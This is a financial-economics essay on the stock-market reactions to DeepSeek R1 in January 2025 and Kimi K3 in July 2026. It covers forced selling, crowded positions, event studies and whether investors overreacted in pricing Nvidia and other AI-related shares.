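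Funds do best to trade near the end of the session because the amount they must trade depends on the whole day's return. Cheng and Madhavan argued that this makes closing prices more volatile, since selling lowers the price and the lower price requires more selling. If each $1 billion of sales lowered Nvidia's price by 0.5 per cent, the $0.1 billion that the fund in the table sells for each 1 per cent fall would lower the price by another 0.05 per cent. A fall of 16.2 per cent from other causes would then grow to 17 per cent.

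Tuzun (2013), in *Are Leveraged and Inverse ETFs the New Portfolio Insurers?*, compared these funds with portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling automatically as prices fall, which contributed to the crash of October 1987. But money from new investors can offset this selling. When investors add F to a fund with a leverage multiple of L, the fund needs L × F of extra exposure, so each new dollar in a two-times fund leads to $2 of buying. Ivanov and Lenkey (2018), in *Do leveraged ETFs really amplify late-day returns and volatility?*, found that money flowing in and out substantially reduced how much American funds had to trade between 2006 and 2014, even when markets were under severe stress.

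### Crowded positions, index weights and options

A position is crowded when many investors hold it for similar reasons and would want to exit at the same time. If ten funds with similar limits own the same share, one fund's sale lowers the price for the other nine and may push them to their own limits. Selling can spread this way even if no fund copies another. A fund short of money may also sell its other popular holdings, so shares unconnected to the news can fall too.

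Nvidia made up roughly 7 per cent of the S&P 500, so managers whose clients judged them against the index needed to hold about that share of their portfolios in Nvidia to keep up with it. Nvidia's fall caused about 1.1 percentage points of the index's 1.5 per cent fall. By Bloomberg's count, falls in Nvidia accounted for eight of the ten largest one-day losses of market value in the S&P 500. Index funds do not have to sell a share because its price has fallen, since its weight in the index falls too, but they do have to sell if customers withdraw money.

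Options can also create forced trading. Suppose a dealer has sold put options on a million Nvidia shares, and each $1 fall in the share price costs the dealer 30 cents per share. The dealer offsets this by selling 300,000 borrowed shares. After a large fall, each further $1 costs 70 cents per share, so the dealer has to sell another 400,000. A dealer who has bought options instead buys shares as the price falls.

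According to *Why vol markets shrugged off Nvidia rout*, dealers across the market were mainly holders rather than sellers of options on 27 January, which helped to prevent a wider fall. The balance in Nvidia's own options may have been different.

### Who traded Nvidia on 27 January

Almost 800 million Nvidia shares traded that Monday at an average price of $120.95, according to Axios' *How retail traders won the Nvidia rout on Monday* (2025). The total, just under $100 billion, was Nvidia's highest dollar volume ever. Only about 3 per cent of the company's shares changed hands, but the price of those trades set the value of all the rest. Heavy volume alone is not a sign of herding, since every sale has a buyer, but it suggests that investors disagreed strongly about what DeepSeek meant.

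Private investors bought $562.2 million more Nvidia stock than they sold, the most since the research firm Vanda began its records in 2014, according to *Retail investors bought record amount of Nvidia stock in DeepSeek rout* (Masoni, 2025). That amount, invested at Monday's average price, would have gained only about $37 million by Tuesday's close, far less than the billions Axios wrote that private investors had made in 24 hours.

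Investors also bought through funds. Greifeld reports in *Tech's day of reckoning spurs biggest dip-buying rush since 2021* that $4.3 billion flowed into the largest fund tracking the Nasdaq 100, almost $1.3 billion into a triple-leveraged chip fund and a record $1 billion into the GraniteShares double-leveraged Nvidia fund.

Axios concluded that the sellers must have been institutions, and found it odd that professionals would wait a week after R1's release to sell. They may have been slow to pay attention to R1, or they may have been protecting their reputations. A manager who was alone in selling Nvidia on 21 January would have looked foolish by the 23rd, after the Stargate rally, but selling on the 27th was easy to defend. No published evidence shows which explanation mattered more.

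Goldman Sachs data suggest that institutions sold, but conflict about hedge funds. Goldman Sachs (2025) reported in a note on Monday's trading that institutional managers had sold about $2.5 billion more in shares than they bought through its desk, while hedge funds were "barely selling". However, Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds take big hit in DeepSeek tech sell-off*, citing a Reuters report on another Goldman update, says that Monday's selling of individual American shares was the largest in six months and that hedge funds sold technology shares for the third session in a row.

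The most likely explanation is that the figures cover different trades. A trading desk's figures cover the orders it carries out itself. Those of a prime broker, the part of a bank that lends to hedge funds, cover its clients' trading more widely. Each source covers only one bank's clients and includes many companies besides Nvidia, so neither measures who sold Nvidia.

Mackenzie of Reuters, citing Goldman's data for 17 to 24 January, reported that many hedge funds had sold technology shares before the weekend, while the smaller number that stayed held bets on rising prices that were their largest in two years. The remaining positions were therefore concentrated. A Bank of America report that week had called hedge funds' large holdings of the biggest technology companies a major worry for investors.

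Hedge funds that pick shares by studying companies lost 1.1 per cent on the day, according to Hedgeweek, while funds that trade by algorithm, which had started the week betting on a fall, gained 1.7 per cent. A loss of that size would rarely force a fund to sell everything, although a single manager inside a large fund could have lost far more.

### Leveraged funds and short sellers

The four American funds with two-times leverage on Nvidia lost 33 to 34 per cent each, McGee of Reuters reported. In London, a three-times leveraged Nvidia product with $172 million in assets lost 51.18 per cent, according to Morningstar's *DeepSeek AI Crash*. Bloomberg's *Triple-Levered Nvidia Traders Are Gutpunched by 52% One-Day Loss* (2025) reports that a product making the opposite bet rose by 58 per cent but held less than $6 million.

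These funds recovered a smaller part of their losses on Tuesday than the shares did. Nvidia lost 9.7 per cent over the two days, while a fund that returned exactly twice the shares' daily move would have lost more than double that, 22.4 per cent.

The GraniteShares fund is the closest real case to the worked example. It had $5.3 billion on the Friday, a figure McGee took from the data firm VettaFi, so by the formula it had to sell about $1.8 billion. But it also had to buy $2 billion because of the $1 billion of new money, so it would have bought a net $0.2 billion or so. If the inflow was nearer $0.8 billion, as its remaining assets of about $4.3 billion suggest, it would have sold a net $0.2 billion or so. Without any inflows, the two next-largest American funds and the London product would together have sold about $0.5 billion. These amounts are small compared with almost $100 billion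 of trading. On Tuesday the GraniteShares fund had to buy about $0.8 billion by the formula, which helped the recovery a little.

The timing also counts against leveraged funds as a main cause, because their rule-based selling comes at the end of the day and Nvidia's fall was nearly complete by lunchtime. Hardy reported in *DeepSeek Success Roils US Markets* that Nvidia was down by as much as 8 per cent before the American market opened, and McKenna reported a fall of 15 per cent during the morning. Goldman's desk saw most of its sell orders early in the session, and at the close its sell orders exceeded its buy orders by only $575 million.

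Short sellers' gains on the Monday made up for only part of the $24.24 billion they had lost on Nvidia in 2024, according to *Nvidia Shorts Made a Killing on the DeepSeek Drop* (Barron's, 2025). They had borrowed and sold only about 1.2 per cent of the shares available for trading. Borrowing Nvidia shares cost just 0.3 per cent a year, so an expert who thought in December that DeepSeek would hurt Nvidia could have bet against the stock cheaply. Few did, perhaps deterred by the previous year's losses.

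A US rule also restricts short selling once a share falls 10 per cent from the previous close. Until the end of the next day, short sellers have to wait behind people selling shares they own. Short sellers could still profit as Nvidia fell further, but they had little power to drive the price down.

### Telling herding from a shared response to news

The data fit a shared response to news better than a general panic. Goldman counted 350 S&P 500 companies whose shares rose on the Monday, and the equal-weighted version of the index ended almost unchanged. Hansen and Alpert (2025), in *AI Stock Rout*, reported gains for Apple and Meta, two of the most widely held shares in the world. Funds that urgently needed cash would probably have sold those too. Forced selling may have deepened the fall in the most crowded AI shares, but there is no evidence that it started the fall.

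Whether institutions herded is much harder to establish, because the causes predict different things that the published data do not cover.

| Cause of the selling | Order of sales | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction to the same news | Investors sell independently | No predictable recovery |
| Information cascade | Later sellers follow earlier ones, even with good private information | Recovers if new information contradicts the cascade |
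| Copying for reputation | Managers follow the peers their clients compare them with | Recovers slowly, as managers wait for each other |
| Forced selling | Borrowers and funds with fixed rules sell after the price has fallen | Recovers soon after the selling ends |

Testing for herding requires records of who sold and when. If managers copied each other, a fund's sales should follow those of its closest competitors by minutes or hours, even after allowing for news and price changes in between. American regulators collect order records in the Consolidated Audit Trail, but outside researchers cannot use it. Even a clear sequence would not prove copying, since managers who read the same news more slowly also sell later.

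The size of the recovery is easier to observe, but it has more than one possible explanation. On Tuesday, Nvidia regained less than half of its loss, as expected if temporary selling caused part of the fall and lower forecasts caused part. The same rebound could also have occurred if investors had all reacted to DeepSeek on Monday and then found the analysts' replies convincing. A full recovery within days, with no new information, would have been clearer evidence of forced selling.

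A better test would compare companies that depended equally on AI spending but had different owners. If those popular with hedge funds fell further, crowding would be a likely reason. Goldman's figures come close to this test. Its basket of hedge funds' favourite shares lost 4 per cent relative to the shares the funds most often bet against, six times a typical daily move. But hedge funds favoured AI companies, so the news alone could have caused a fall that large.

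The same difficulty applies to the market's reaction to Kimi K3, released in July 2026. On 9 July, Mackenzie and Cooper's *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August* reported that many hedge funds had lost money in crowded trades over the preceding weeks. By 22 July, in Goldman Sachs' *Are hedge funds still bullish on AI stocks*, Lin was describing the largest cumulative selling of technology shares in his records. He considered it a "healthy reset" and thought hedge funds still believed in AI shares. Any fall in chip shares that month therefore partly reflects sales by funds cutting crowded positions, whatever they thought of the new model.

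## Which companies lost and which gained

If investors sold on 27 January 2025 because they expected labs to need less computing, making AI cheaper, companies that sell chips, servers and electricity to data centres should have fallen, while companies that buy AI should have held up or risen. A general panic would have hurt nearly all shares, and the riskiest ones most. Economists compare companies using an event study, which removes the part of each share's movement that came from the market as a whole.

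### How an event study works

The economist takes a period before the event, often about a year, and fits a line to the share's daily returns:

R = α + β × M + e

R is the share's return on one day, and M is the return of a broad index such as the S&P 500. β (beta) is the share's sensitivity to the market, so a share with a β of 2 typically falls by 2 per cent when the market falls by 1 per cent. α is the share's average return on days when the market does not move, and is usually close to zero. The remainder, e, comes mostly from news about the company or its industry.

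The abnormal return on the day of the event is the actual return minus the return that the line predicts:

abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

Suppose Nvidia had a β of 2 and an α of zero. The S&P 500 fell by 1.5 per cent on the Monday, so the line predicts a fall of 3 per cent for Nvidia. The shares fell by 17 per cent, an abnormal loss of 14 points. On Tuesday the index rose by 0.9 per cent and Nvidia by 8.8 per cent, an abnormal gain of 7 points. The cumulative abnormal return over the two days is therefore −7 per cent.

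The economist then compares the result with the share's ordinary fluctuations. If e has a standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) of 2.5 per cent a day, Monday's abnormal fall was more than five times that. Over two days the standard deviation is about 3.5 per cent, so the abnormal loss of 7 per cent is only twice that.

The result therefore depends on the window, the days included in the calculation. A long window captures early and late reactions, but also more unrelated news. Nvidia's six daily returns from 21 to 28 January add up to −4.5 per cent before any adjustment for the market, because gains after the Stargate announcement offset part of the losses. Someone who held the shares throughout lost 6.4 per cent, so some economists compound the returns instead of adding them.

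### The limits of a single date

When economists study hundreds of company mergers on different dates, unrelated news tends to cancel out. R1 was a single release, and it came out on the day of President Trump's inauguration, at the start of an earnings season and a day before the Stargate announcement. An event study of the release can measure how unusual a share's return was in that period, but it cannot identify which piece of news caused it.

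Studying many companies helps less than one might expect, because their shares move together. Suppose n companies each have abnormal returns with a standard deviation of s, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ. The standard deviation of their average is

s × √((1 + (n − 1) × ρ)/n)

If the returns of 700 companies have a standard deviation of 8 per cent and are independent, the standard error of their average is 0.3 per cent. If the average correlation between them is only 0.02, the standard error rises to 1.2 per cent, and an average gain of 1 per cent could easily arise by chance. The conference paper *Silicon Disruption* (2025) reports a significant fall in American chip shares after R1, but chip shares are much more closely correlated than this, so testing several of them gives little more evidence than testing one.

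Nvidia was also so large that its own fall lowered the index used to estimate its abnormal fall. Without Nvidia, the S&P 500 would have lost only about 0.4 per cent on the Monday. With that figure and the same β of 2, Nvidia's predicted fall is less than 1 per cent and its abnormal fall is about 16 percentage points instead of 14.

### Winners and losers on 27 January 2025

Most of the figures in the table come from Hansen and Alpert, and Amazon's comes from Taboga. None is adjusted for the market's movement, but the market fell only 1.5 per cent, so the adjustment would seldom make much difference.

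| Company | Business | Change on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Vistra | Electricity | −28% |
| Arista Networks | Network equipment for data centres | about −22% |
| GE Vernova | Turbines and electrical equipment | −21.5% |
| Constellation Energy | Electricity, mostly nuclear | −20.8% |
| Broadcom | Chips | −17% |
| Oracle | Software and cloud computing | about −14% |
| Dell | Servers and personal computers | about −9% |
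| Alphabet | Search, cloud computing, AI models | −4.2% |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing | −2.1% |
| Amazon | Shopping and cloud computing | +0.2% |
| Meta | Social media, open-weight models | +1.9% |
| Apple | Phones and computers | +3.3% |
| Salesforce | Business software | about +4% |

Shares in companies further back in the chip supply chain fell too. Fortune (2025) reported losses of more than 15 per cent for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, and nearly 8 per cent for ASML, the Dutch company that makes TSMC's most important machines. These figures were probably taken before the market closed, since Fortune also reported a loss of more than 19 per cent for Broadcom, which was down by less at the close.

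The power producers are the best evidence against a general panic. Investors who fear a recession often buy electricity companies, because people still need electricity in bad times. Yet Vistra lost more than Nvidia. Investors had bid up Vistra and Constellation because they expected data centres to need enormous amounts of power. Southern, Duke Energy and American Electric Power, which depend more on ordinary homes and firms, all rose. A fund of uranium and nuclear companies lost 11.1 per cent, more than the 9.8 per cent lost by a large fund of chip shares.

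Many investors moved money from "growth" shares to "value" shares, which are cheap relative to a company's profits or assets. Hansen and Alpert reported that large American growth companies lost 3.11 per cent, while large value companies gained 1.69 per cent.

Cheaper AI lowers cloud companies' costs and could attract customers, but Microsoft and Alphabet also sold access to expensive models that now had a cheap rival, so small falls in their share prices are plausible. Dan Romanoff of Morningstar expected Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet to benefit from cheaper models in the long run. Meta gave its own models away and spent heavily on computing, so it had more to gain and less to lose from cheap AI.

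The pattern fits the explanation that AI became cheaper much better than it fits panic, but two other explanations predict nearly the same losers. Investors may have been leaving a popular trade, since chip makers and power producers had risen most during the AI boom. Apple's gain fits this explanation because the company had lagged in AI, but Meta's does not, because its shares had just reached a record. Investors may also have feared that a new Chinese rival would leave American labs with less money for data centres, regardless of how much computing the rival had used.

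### Zhao's study of AI users and suppliers

Many explanations can fit a few well-known companies, so a better test covers thousands. In a preliminary draft from July 2025, Zhao tested whether companies likely to use generative AI, which produces text and images, gained from R1's release.

Zhao started with 5,847 companies listed in the United States and removed those with missing data, along with 219 that make AI models, computers or chips. That left 3,474. Zhao then searched the transcripts of each company's quarterly calls with investors in 2023 and 2024 for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model", and counted the company as exposed if anyone had used one. This picked out 733 companies, or 21 per cent of the sample. The measure is crude, but it uses only words spoken before R1 came out, so the release cannot have influenced it.

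The event window ran from 21 January, the first trading day after R1, to 28 January, when American searches for DeepSeek peaked. Zhao calculated abnormal returns with the three-factor model of Eugene Fama and Kenneth French. It adds two terms to the line above, one for the difference in return between small and large companies and one for the difference between value and growth shares. The second term matters here because value shares did much better than growth shares on the Monday.

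Zhao then compared exposed companies with the rest, controlling for size, age, debt, profitability, research spending and other characteristics, and finally for industry.

| Comparison | Difference in abnormal return |
|---|---|
| Exposed companies, no allowance for other characteristics | +2.3 points |
| Allowing for company characteristics | +1.1 points |
| Allowing for industry as well | +1.2 points |
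| Companies that had discussed only older kinds of AI | −0.2 points |
| Placebo: companies that had discussed tariffs | 0.0 points |
| Placebo: exposed companies in the six trading days before R1 | −0.6 points |

The first difference halves when Zhao controls for the type of company, leaving 1.2 percentage points as the main result. The exposed companies were worth about $16.7 trillion together, so 1.2 per cent is about $200 billion. That is their gain relative to other companies, not the rise in their combined value.

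The $200 billion estimate is probably too high because the 1.2 per cent average counts a small company as much as Walmart, and small companies gained more. Zhao separately found that exposed companies above the median size gained only 0.7 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Large companies account for nearly all of the $16.7 trillion, and 0.7 per cent of that total is $117 billion.

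The gain was also concentrated in business and personal services. Exposed companies there gained about 3.8 points on comparable companies, while those in all other industries gained 0.2. Business services includes most software companies, which fits the idea that cheap models help those who build products on them. Because the category also includes firms that have little to do with software, such as staffing agencies, controlling for industry does not remove a general rise in software shares, which might have come from investors moving money out of chips.

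A placebo test repeats the calculation where there should be no effect. Tariffs were much in the news that January, so a gain for companies that had talked about them would have suggested that the method picks up any topical subject. The test found no such gain. The result for the six days before R1 is also indistinguishable from zero by Zhao's test. But the difference was still 0.6 points with no release to cause it, half as large as the main result and in the opposite direction. Repeating the calculation for fifty or a hundred other six-day periods would show how often a gap of 1.2 points appears by chance.

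That would also account for the correlation between shares. Zhao treats the companies' returns as independent after the adjustments and estimates the uncertainty of the main result at about half a point. If software shares tend to rise and fall together for reasons the adjustments miss, the true uncertainty is larger, and 1.2 points may not be far outside the normal range.

Other evidence in the draft supports Zhao's interpretation. Exposed companies gained a further 2.2 points over the following month. They were also 11.5 percentage points more likely than others to tell investors by mid-April that they used or planned to use DeepSeek's models or similar open ones. The gains were larger among young companies and those short of money, as one would expect if cost had kept them from using AI.

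Zhao grouped seven large technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Apple, with the makers of computers and electronic equipment, for a total of 217 suppliers. Their average abnormal return over the same six days was −4.6 per cent, and those that had discussed generative AI lost about 3 percentage points more than the others. The group is rough because it includes Apple and Meta, which rose on the Monday. But every company has equal weight, so the average mostly describes smaller hardware makers. Their losses suggest that the sell-off went well beyond Nvidia and the handful of other shares that hedge funds favoured.

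Zhao found an even larger gain among 4,600 Chinese companies, but some details of the draft still need correcting. For example, the test statistics for this result differ between the text and the table.

Zhao's finding that suppliers lost and users gained fits equally well with investors reacting to R1's low training cost or to the free availability of a strong model. R1 was both cheap to train and open, so no study of its release alone can separate the two explanations.

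### Kimi K3, a strong model at a higher price

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 comes closer to separating them. Moonshot released the model, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, four times as many as R1, on 16 July 2026 New York time (early on 17 July in Beijing) and promised to publish the weights. Like R1, it was a Chinese model that came close to the best American ones, but unlike R1 it was not very cheap. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

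Taboga compared several models by price per token and by the total cost of running each one through Artificial Analysis's tests. The total cost is the better guide because models differ in how many tokens they produce. K3 produced about 130 million tokens on the tests, roughly twice the median.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Cost of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
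| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | $712 |

K3 cost 29 per cent less to test than GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas R1's price had been a twenty-seventh of o1's. K3 cost more than three times as much as GLM-5.2, a slightly weaker open-weight model from the Chinese lab Zhipu AI, and was the slowest of the six models that Taboga compared. Moonshot made no claim like DeepSeek's about training costs.

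If chip shares fell in January 2025 because of news of lower costs, Nvidia's shares should have fallen much less after K3 than after R1. Taboga compared share prices around the two releases, measuring the change between the closes on 24 and 27 January 2025 for R1 and on 15 and 17 July 2026 for K3.

| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
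| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| MiniMax | not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | not yet listed | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount after R1 and K3, but different companies lost most. Taboga concluded that R1 was news about the "production function" for AI, the relation between the computing used and the quality of the model. Investors learned that a model of a given quality needed fewer chips than they had assumed, so they sold shares in chip makers. K3 was news about the number of suppliers, because it added another lab that could offer a model near the frontier at roughly the existing price. The labs competing most closely with it lost most.

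Zhipu and MiniMax were such labs. Before K3, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was the highest-scoring open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's index. Alibaba, Tencent and the phone maker Xiaomi also publish strong open-weight models, but Xiaomi rose by 3.9 per cent and the other two barely fell. Taboga argues that these three companies can earn money from AI even if models become interchangeable, because they have customers, cloud services, devices and other businesses. Zhipu and MiniMax depend on having a better model than their competitors.

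In an event-study calculation with a β of 2 and a market fall of 1.5 per cent, Nvidia's predicted loss was 3 per cent in both windows. Its abnormal loss, the amount beyond that prediction, was 14 points after R1 but only 1.6 points after K3, which is well within the ordinary variation of two trading days. Nvidia's total loss after K3 still exceeded Zhipu's entire market value, but most of it was what one would expect from a market fall of that size.

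The contrast is weaker for the labs because Zhipu and MiniMax were not yet listed in January 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic were private. If a company like Zhipu had been listed then, R1 might have cut its value by a third too. K3 did much less damage to chip makers than R1 did, but the comparison doesn't show that R1 did less damage to rival labs.

### What else happened in July 2026

Taboga did not adjust his returns for market-wide moves or other news, and he described them as patterns, not estimates of what the releases caused. He noted that the K3 window also included company results, a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. He warned that the falls do not even set an upper limit on K3's effect, because some of the other news may have pushed prices up and some down.

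Chip shares had been falling on and off for about a month. On Friday 17 July, ABC News' *What to know about the AI chip stock selloff* (2026) reported that a fund of the 25 largest American chip companies was 9.5 per cent lower than a month earlier, though part of that loss came within Taboga's window. The article attributed the slump to investors taking profits, the cost of AI investment and the prospect of higher interest rates, and did not mention K3. TSMC had just reported better results than analysts expected but also announced higher capital expenditure, and its shares fell by more than 3 per cent.

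Much of the loss in Taboga's window came on Thursday 16 July, when American investors had at most a few hours to react to K3. Chip shares fell 4.3 per cent that day, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends lower as chip weakness offsets solid earnings, economic data* (2026). Alphabet fell nearly 4.5 per cent after reports that it had delayed its next model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, and the reports also pulled down Meta, Nvidia and Amazon, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as chip stocks sink on AI spending concerns* (2026). Thursday's fall was about two-thirds of Alphabet's loss over the two days.

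Nvidia fell by 2.21 per cent on the Friday, the first full day after K3's release, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks slide as semiconductors slip into technical bear market* (2026). It must therefore have lost slightly more on the Thursday, about 2.4 per cent. Netflix fell by 7.26 per cent on the Friday, more than three times as much as Nvidia, after a disappointing revenue forecast.

Sources differ on how far chip shares as a whole fell on the Friday. The Edge Singapore gave 3.9 per cent for the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index. But if the index lost 4.3 per cent on the Thursday, Taboga's two-day figure of 5.8 per cent implies a fall of only about 1.6 per cent on the Friday. The higher figure may date from before buyers returned late in the afternoon, as Xinhua reported.

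Zhipu's shares also began to fall before Moonshot released K3. They lost 28.49 per cent on Friday 17 July, and MiniMax's lost 15.62 per cent, according to TechWeb's *智谱跌超28% MiniMax跌超15%* (2026). Zhipu had lost 35.1 per cent since Wednesday's close, so it must have lost about 9 per cent on Thursday, when the Hong Kong market closed hours before the release. MiniMax lost less than 2 per cent that day.

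Zhipu fell by another 19.56 per cent on Monday 20 July, after the end of Taboga's window. Since the release, it had lost more than 42 per cent in two trading days. Huxiu's *智谱AI两个交易日跌超3000亿港元，Kimi K3发布打破估值逻辑* (2026), an analysis from a Chinese business-news site, treated K3 as the trigger for a fall that had deeper causes:

- Early shareholders in Zhipu and MiniMax had just become free to sell, which put many more shares on the market.
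- Zhipu had raised about HK$31 billion that month by selling new shares and expected to spend all of it within 18 months.
- Even after the fall, its market value was about 53 times its yearly recurring revenue, compared with 34 times for OpenAI and 16 for Anthropic.

Huxiu added that investors had paid extra for Zhipu's shares because they had few other ways to invest in a Chinese AI lab, and that Moonshot was now preparing its own listing in Hong Kong. Moonshot could take investors from Zhipu even if it took no customers, which is a different kind of competition from the one Taboga described.

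Shares in these two labs were also very volatile. On 26 June, three weeks before K3, both fell by more than 10 per cent during the day, according to Eastmoney's *港股大模型概念股震荡下挫 智谱、MINIMAX-W均跌超10%* (2026). An event study would compare the July losses with swings like those. By that standard, MiniMax's 15.6 per cent fall on the Friday is much less remarkable than the same fall would be at Nvidia, though Zhipu's 28.5 per cent fall is still extreme.

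### K3 as news about costs

Many reports at the time described K3 much as earlier reports had described R1. Yang (2026) wrote in *Kimi K3 sparks new 'DeepSeek moment,' reshaping AI's winners and losers* that K3 matched leading American models on several important tasks "at only a fraction of the cost". MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* linked that Friday's fall in the Nasdaq to a Chinese model that had achieved such results with less computing. The Edge Singapore called K3 the trigger for the chip sell-off, and Gordon (2026) made the comparison with DeepSeek in his headline, *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*.

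If investors believed these accounts, they would have seen K3 as news about costs, whatever the prices showed. The accounts had some basis, since K3's output tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's and less than a third as much as Fable 5's. Someone who compared only those prices would not have known that K3 uses more tokens.

A new competitor can also hurt chip makers without any news about costs. Steve Hou of the research firm Silicon Data told MarketWatch that capable open models would put pressure on the prices that leading labs can charge. Those labs would then have less money to spend on computing. In ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026), Mark Malek of Siebert Financial said that each free model near the frontier made it harder to believe that spending on data centres would pay off. The Next Web considered K3 one of several triggers and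 thought this fear mattered more. A fall in chip shares is therefore consistent with both cost news and new competition, and only the size of the fall can help to tell which caused it.

Other share prices suggest that investors did not expect K3 to reduce demand for hardware by much. Micron was up by 3.5 per cent and SanDisk by nearly 2 on the Friday afternoon, according to ABC News, although memory makers had fallen on the Thursday. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters needs a lot of memory, and ChinaTechNews listed memory makers among K3's winners. Shares in the Chinese chip maker SMIC rose by as much as 5.4 per cent in Shanghai on the Monday because investors expected competition between labs to increase spending on infrastructure. After R1, by contrast, Micron had fallen along with Nvidia.

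Cloud companies are harder to classify as winners or losers. Malik Ahmed Khan of Morningstar called that Friday's selling of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft "misplaced" because he did not believe that American companies or government agencies would adopt Chinese open-weight models to save money. But Taboga cites an American start-up, Lindy, that had reportedly already moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

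Taboga's reading fits the prices better than the cost reading, mainly because so little of Nvidia's loss was abnormal. His evidence that K3 hurt rival labs is good for the Friday, when Zhipu and MiniMax fell far more than the market within hours of the release. Their later losses are harder to attribute to K3. Both fell again in mid-August, Zhipu by nearly 17 per cent and MiniMax by 12 per cent in one morning, a few days after Zhipu released a new model. The Chinese journalist 吕 (2026), in *港股“大模型双雄”股价下跌，稀缺性溢价正加速瓦解*, attributed these falls to investors' disappointment with the model, worries about prices and results, and the growing number of labs they could invest in.

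In October 2026 Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, and shares in MiniMax and Zhipu fell sharply again, according to IT-Times' *KI-Markt im Umbruch* (2026). An economist could measure both companies' abnormal returns after each major release by a rival and compare them with their returns on other days and with Nvidia's. If the two labs' shares fell consistently on those dates and Nvidia's did not, coincidental news would be a much less likely explanation for what happened in July.

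## Whether the market overreacted, and what that says about AI hardware valuations

Many people have concluded that investors overreacted to DeepSeek. A year after the sell-off, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called it a "massive overreaction" at the World Economic Forum in Davos, according to Insurance Journal. People who argue about this often mix up three judgements:

- Investors moved Nvidia's price further than the information they had that day justified.
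- The collapse in chip sales that they feared did not happen.
- Nvidia's shares were too expensive before they fell.

Economists call a price move an overreaction only if it was larger than the information available at the time justified. The other two judgements can be true even if the market did not overreact.

### Why a false alarm does not prove an overreaction

Nvidia's quarterly revenue has almost tripled since the sell-off, so the feared collapse in chip demand has not happened so far. But if there was a real chance of a collapse at the time, the shares should still have fallen.

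Suppose investors were right to see a 34 per cent chance that demand would collapse and halve Nvidia's value, which would justify a 17 per cent fall. Or suppose the evidence supported only a 10 per cent chance, so they overreacted. The probability of no collapse is 66 per cent in the first case and 90 per cent in the second, so seeing no collapse favours overreaction by 90 to 66, or 1.36 to 1. Someone who had thought the two cases equally likely should now put the chance of an overreaction at 58 per cent. It would take about ten similar scares, all false alarms, to raise the odds to 20 to 1.

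Economists test for overreaction by looking at many price moves together. Werner De Bondt and Richard Thaler found in 1985 that American shares with the worst returns over three years beat those with the best by about 25 percentage points over the next three. Eugene Fama replied in 1998 that studies had found underreaction about as often as overreaction, which is what chance would produce in an efficient market. The DeepSeek sell-off is a single case, and people remember it because the fall was so large.

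The evidence available on the day is a better guide. Monday's price required a rise of 34 points in the probability of a collapse, which was hard to defend because R1 revealed little about how demand would respond to cheaper AI. By Tuesday's close, Nvidia was only 9.6 per cent below Friday's price, which required a rise of 19 points. The case that the market overreacted is therefore fairly good for Monday's price but much weaker for Tuesday's.

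By Morningstar's estimate, Nvidia's shares went from overpriced to underpriced, while Damodaran thought they were overpriced even after the fall. Investors could have overreacted to the news and still brought the share price closer to Nvidia's value.

### Nvidia's share price since the sell-off

The table follows Nvidia's closing price from the Friday before the sell-off. The figures marked "about" are calculated from percentage changes.

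| Date | Price | Compared with 27 January 2025 | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 January 2025 | $142.62 | +20% | Last close before the sell-off |
| 27 January 2025 | $118.42 | | Sell-off |
| 20 February 2025 | $140.11 | +18% | Near-recovery |
| 4 April 2025 | $94.31 | −20% | Two days after President Trump announced broad tariffs |
| 25 June 2025 | $154.31 | +30% | First record close since early January |
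| Late January 2026 | about $187 | +58% | One year after the sell-off |
| 6 October 2026 | about $241 | +104% | Record |
| 11 November 2026 | about $174 | +47% | Board accepts Jensen Huang's resignation |
| 20 November 2026 | $125.53 | +6% | News of an accounting inquiry |
| 23 November 2026 | about $165 | +39% | Huang returns |
| 4 December 2026 | about $139 | +17% | Nvidia delays its quarterly report |

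Nvidia had recovered nearly all its losses by 20 February 2025, but other news then pushed the price down. Trump's tariffs threatened world trade, and Nvidia rose about 19 per cent on 9 April, when he paused most of them. A week later the shares fell 7 per cent after Nvidia disclosed that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China and expected a $5.5 billion charge. Because of these events, the share price can't show how long the DeepSeek scare lasted. The export limits may also have been partly connected to DeepSeek, since Amodei and others had used its success to argue for tighter controls.

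Insurance Journal reported that Nvidia was up 58 per cent a year after the sell-off, and described the idea that DeepSeek had made AI cheap as largely a mirage so far. That gain is measured from Monday's low price, and was 31 per cent from Friday's close. Some of it would have occurred even if investors had priced the risk correctly. A share that falls 17 per cent because of a risk should rise by about 20 per cent when the risk disappears, or about 33 per cent if it also earns a normal yearly return of 10 per cent. The rest of the 58 per cent came from other good news or from an earlier mistake in the price.

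By 4 December 2026, the shares were slightly below their price on the Friday before the sell-off, although revenue had almost tripled. A buyer at Monday's close had gained 17 per cent, less than the S&P 500's 21 per cent. Judged by the share price, selling looked foolish on 6 October and much less so on 20 November, although nobody had learned anything new about DeepSeek's costs in between.

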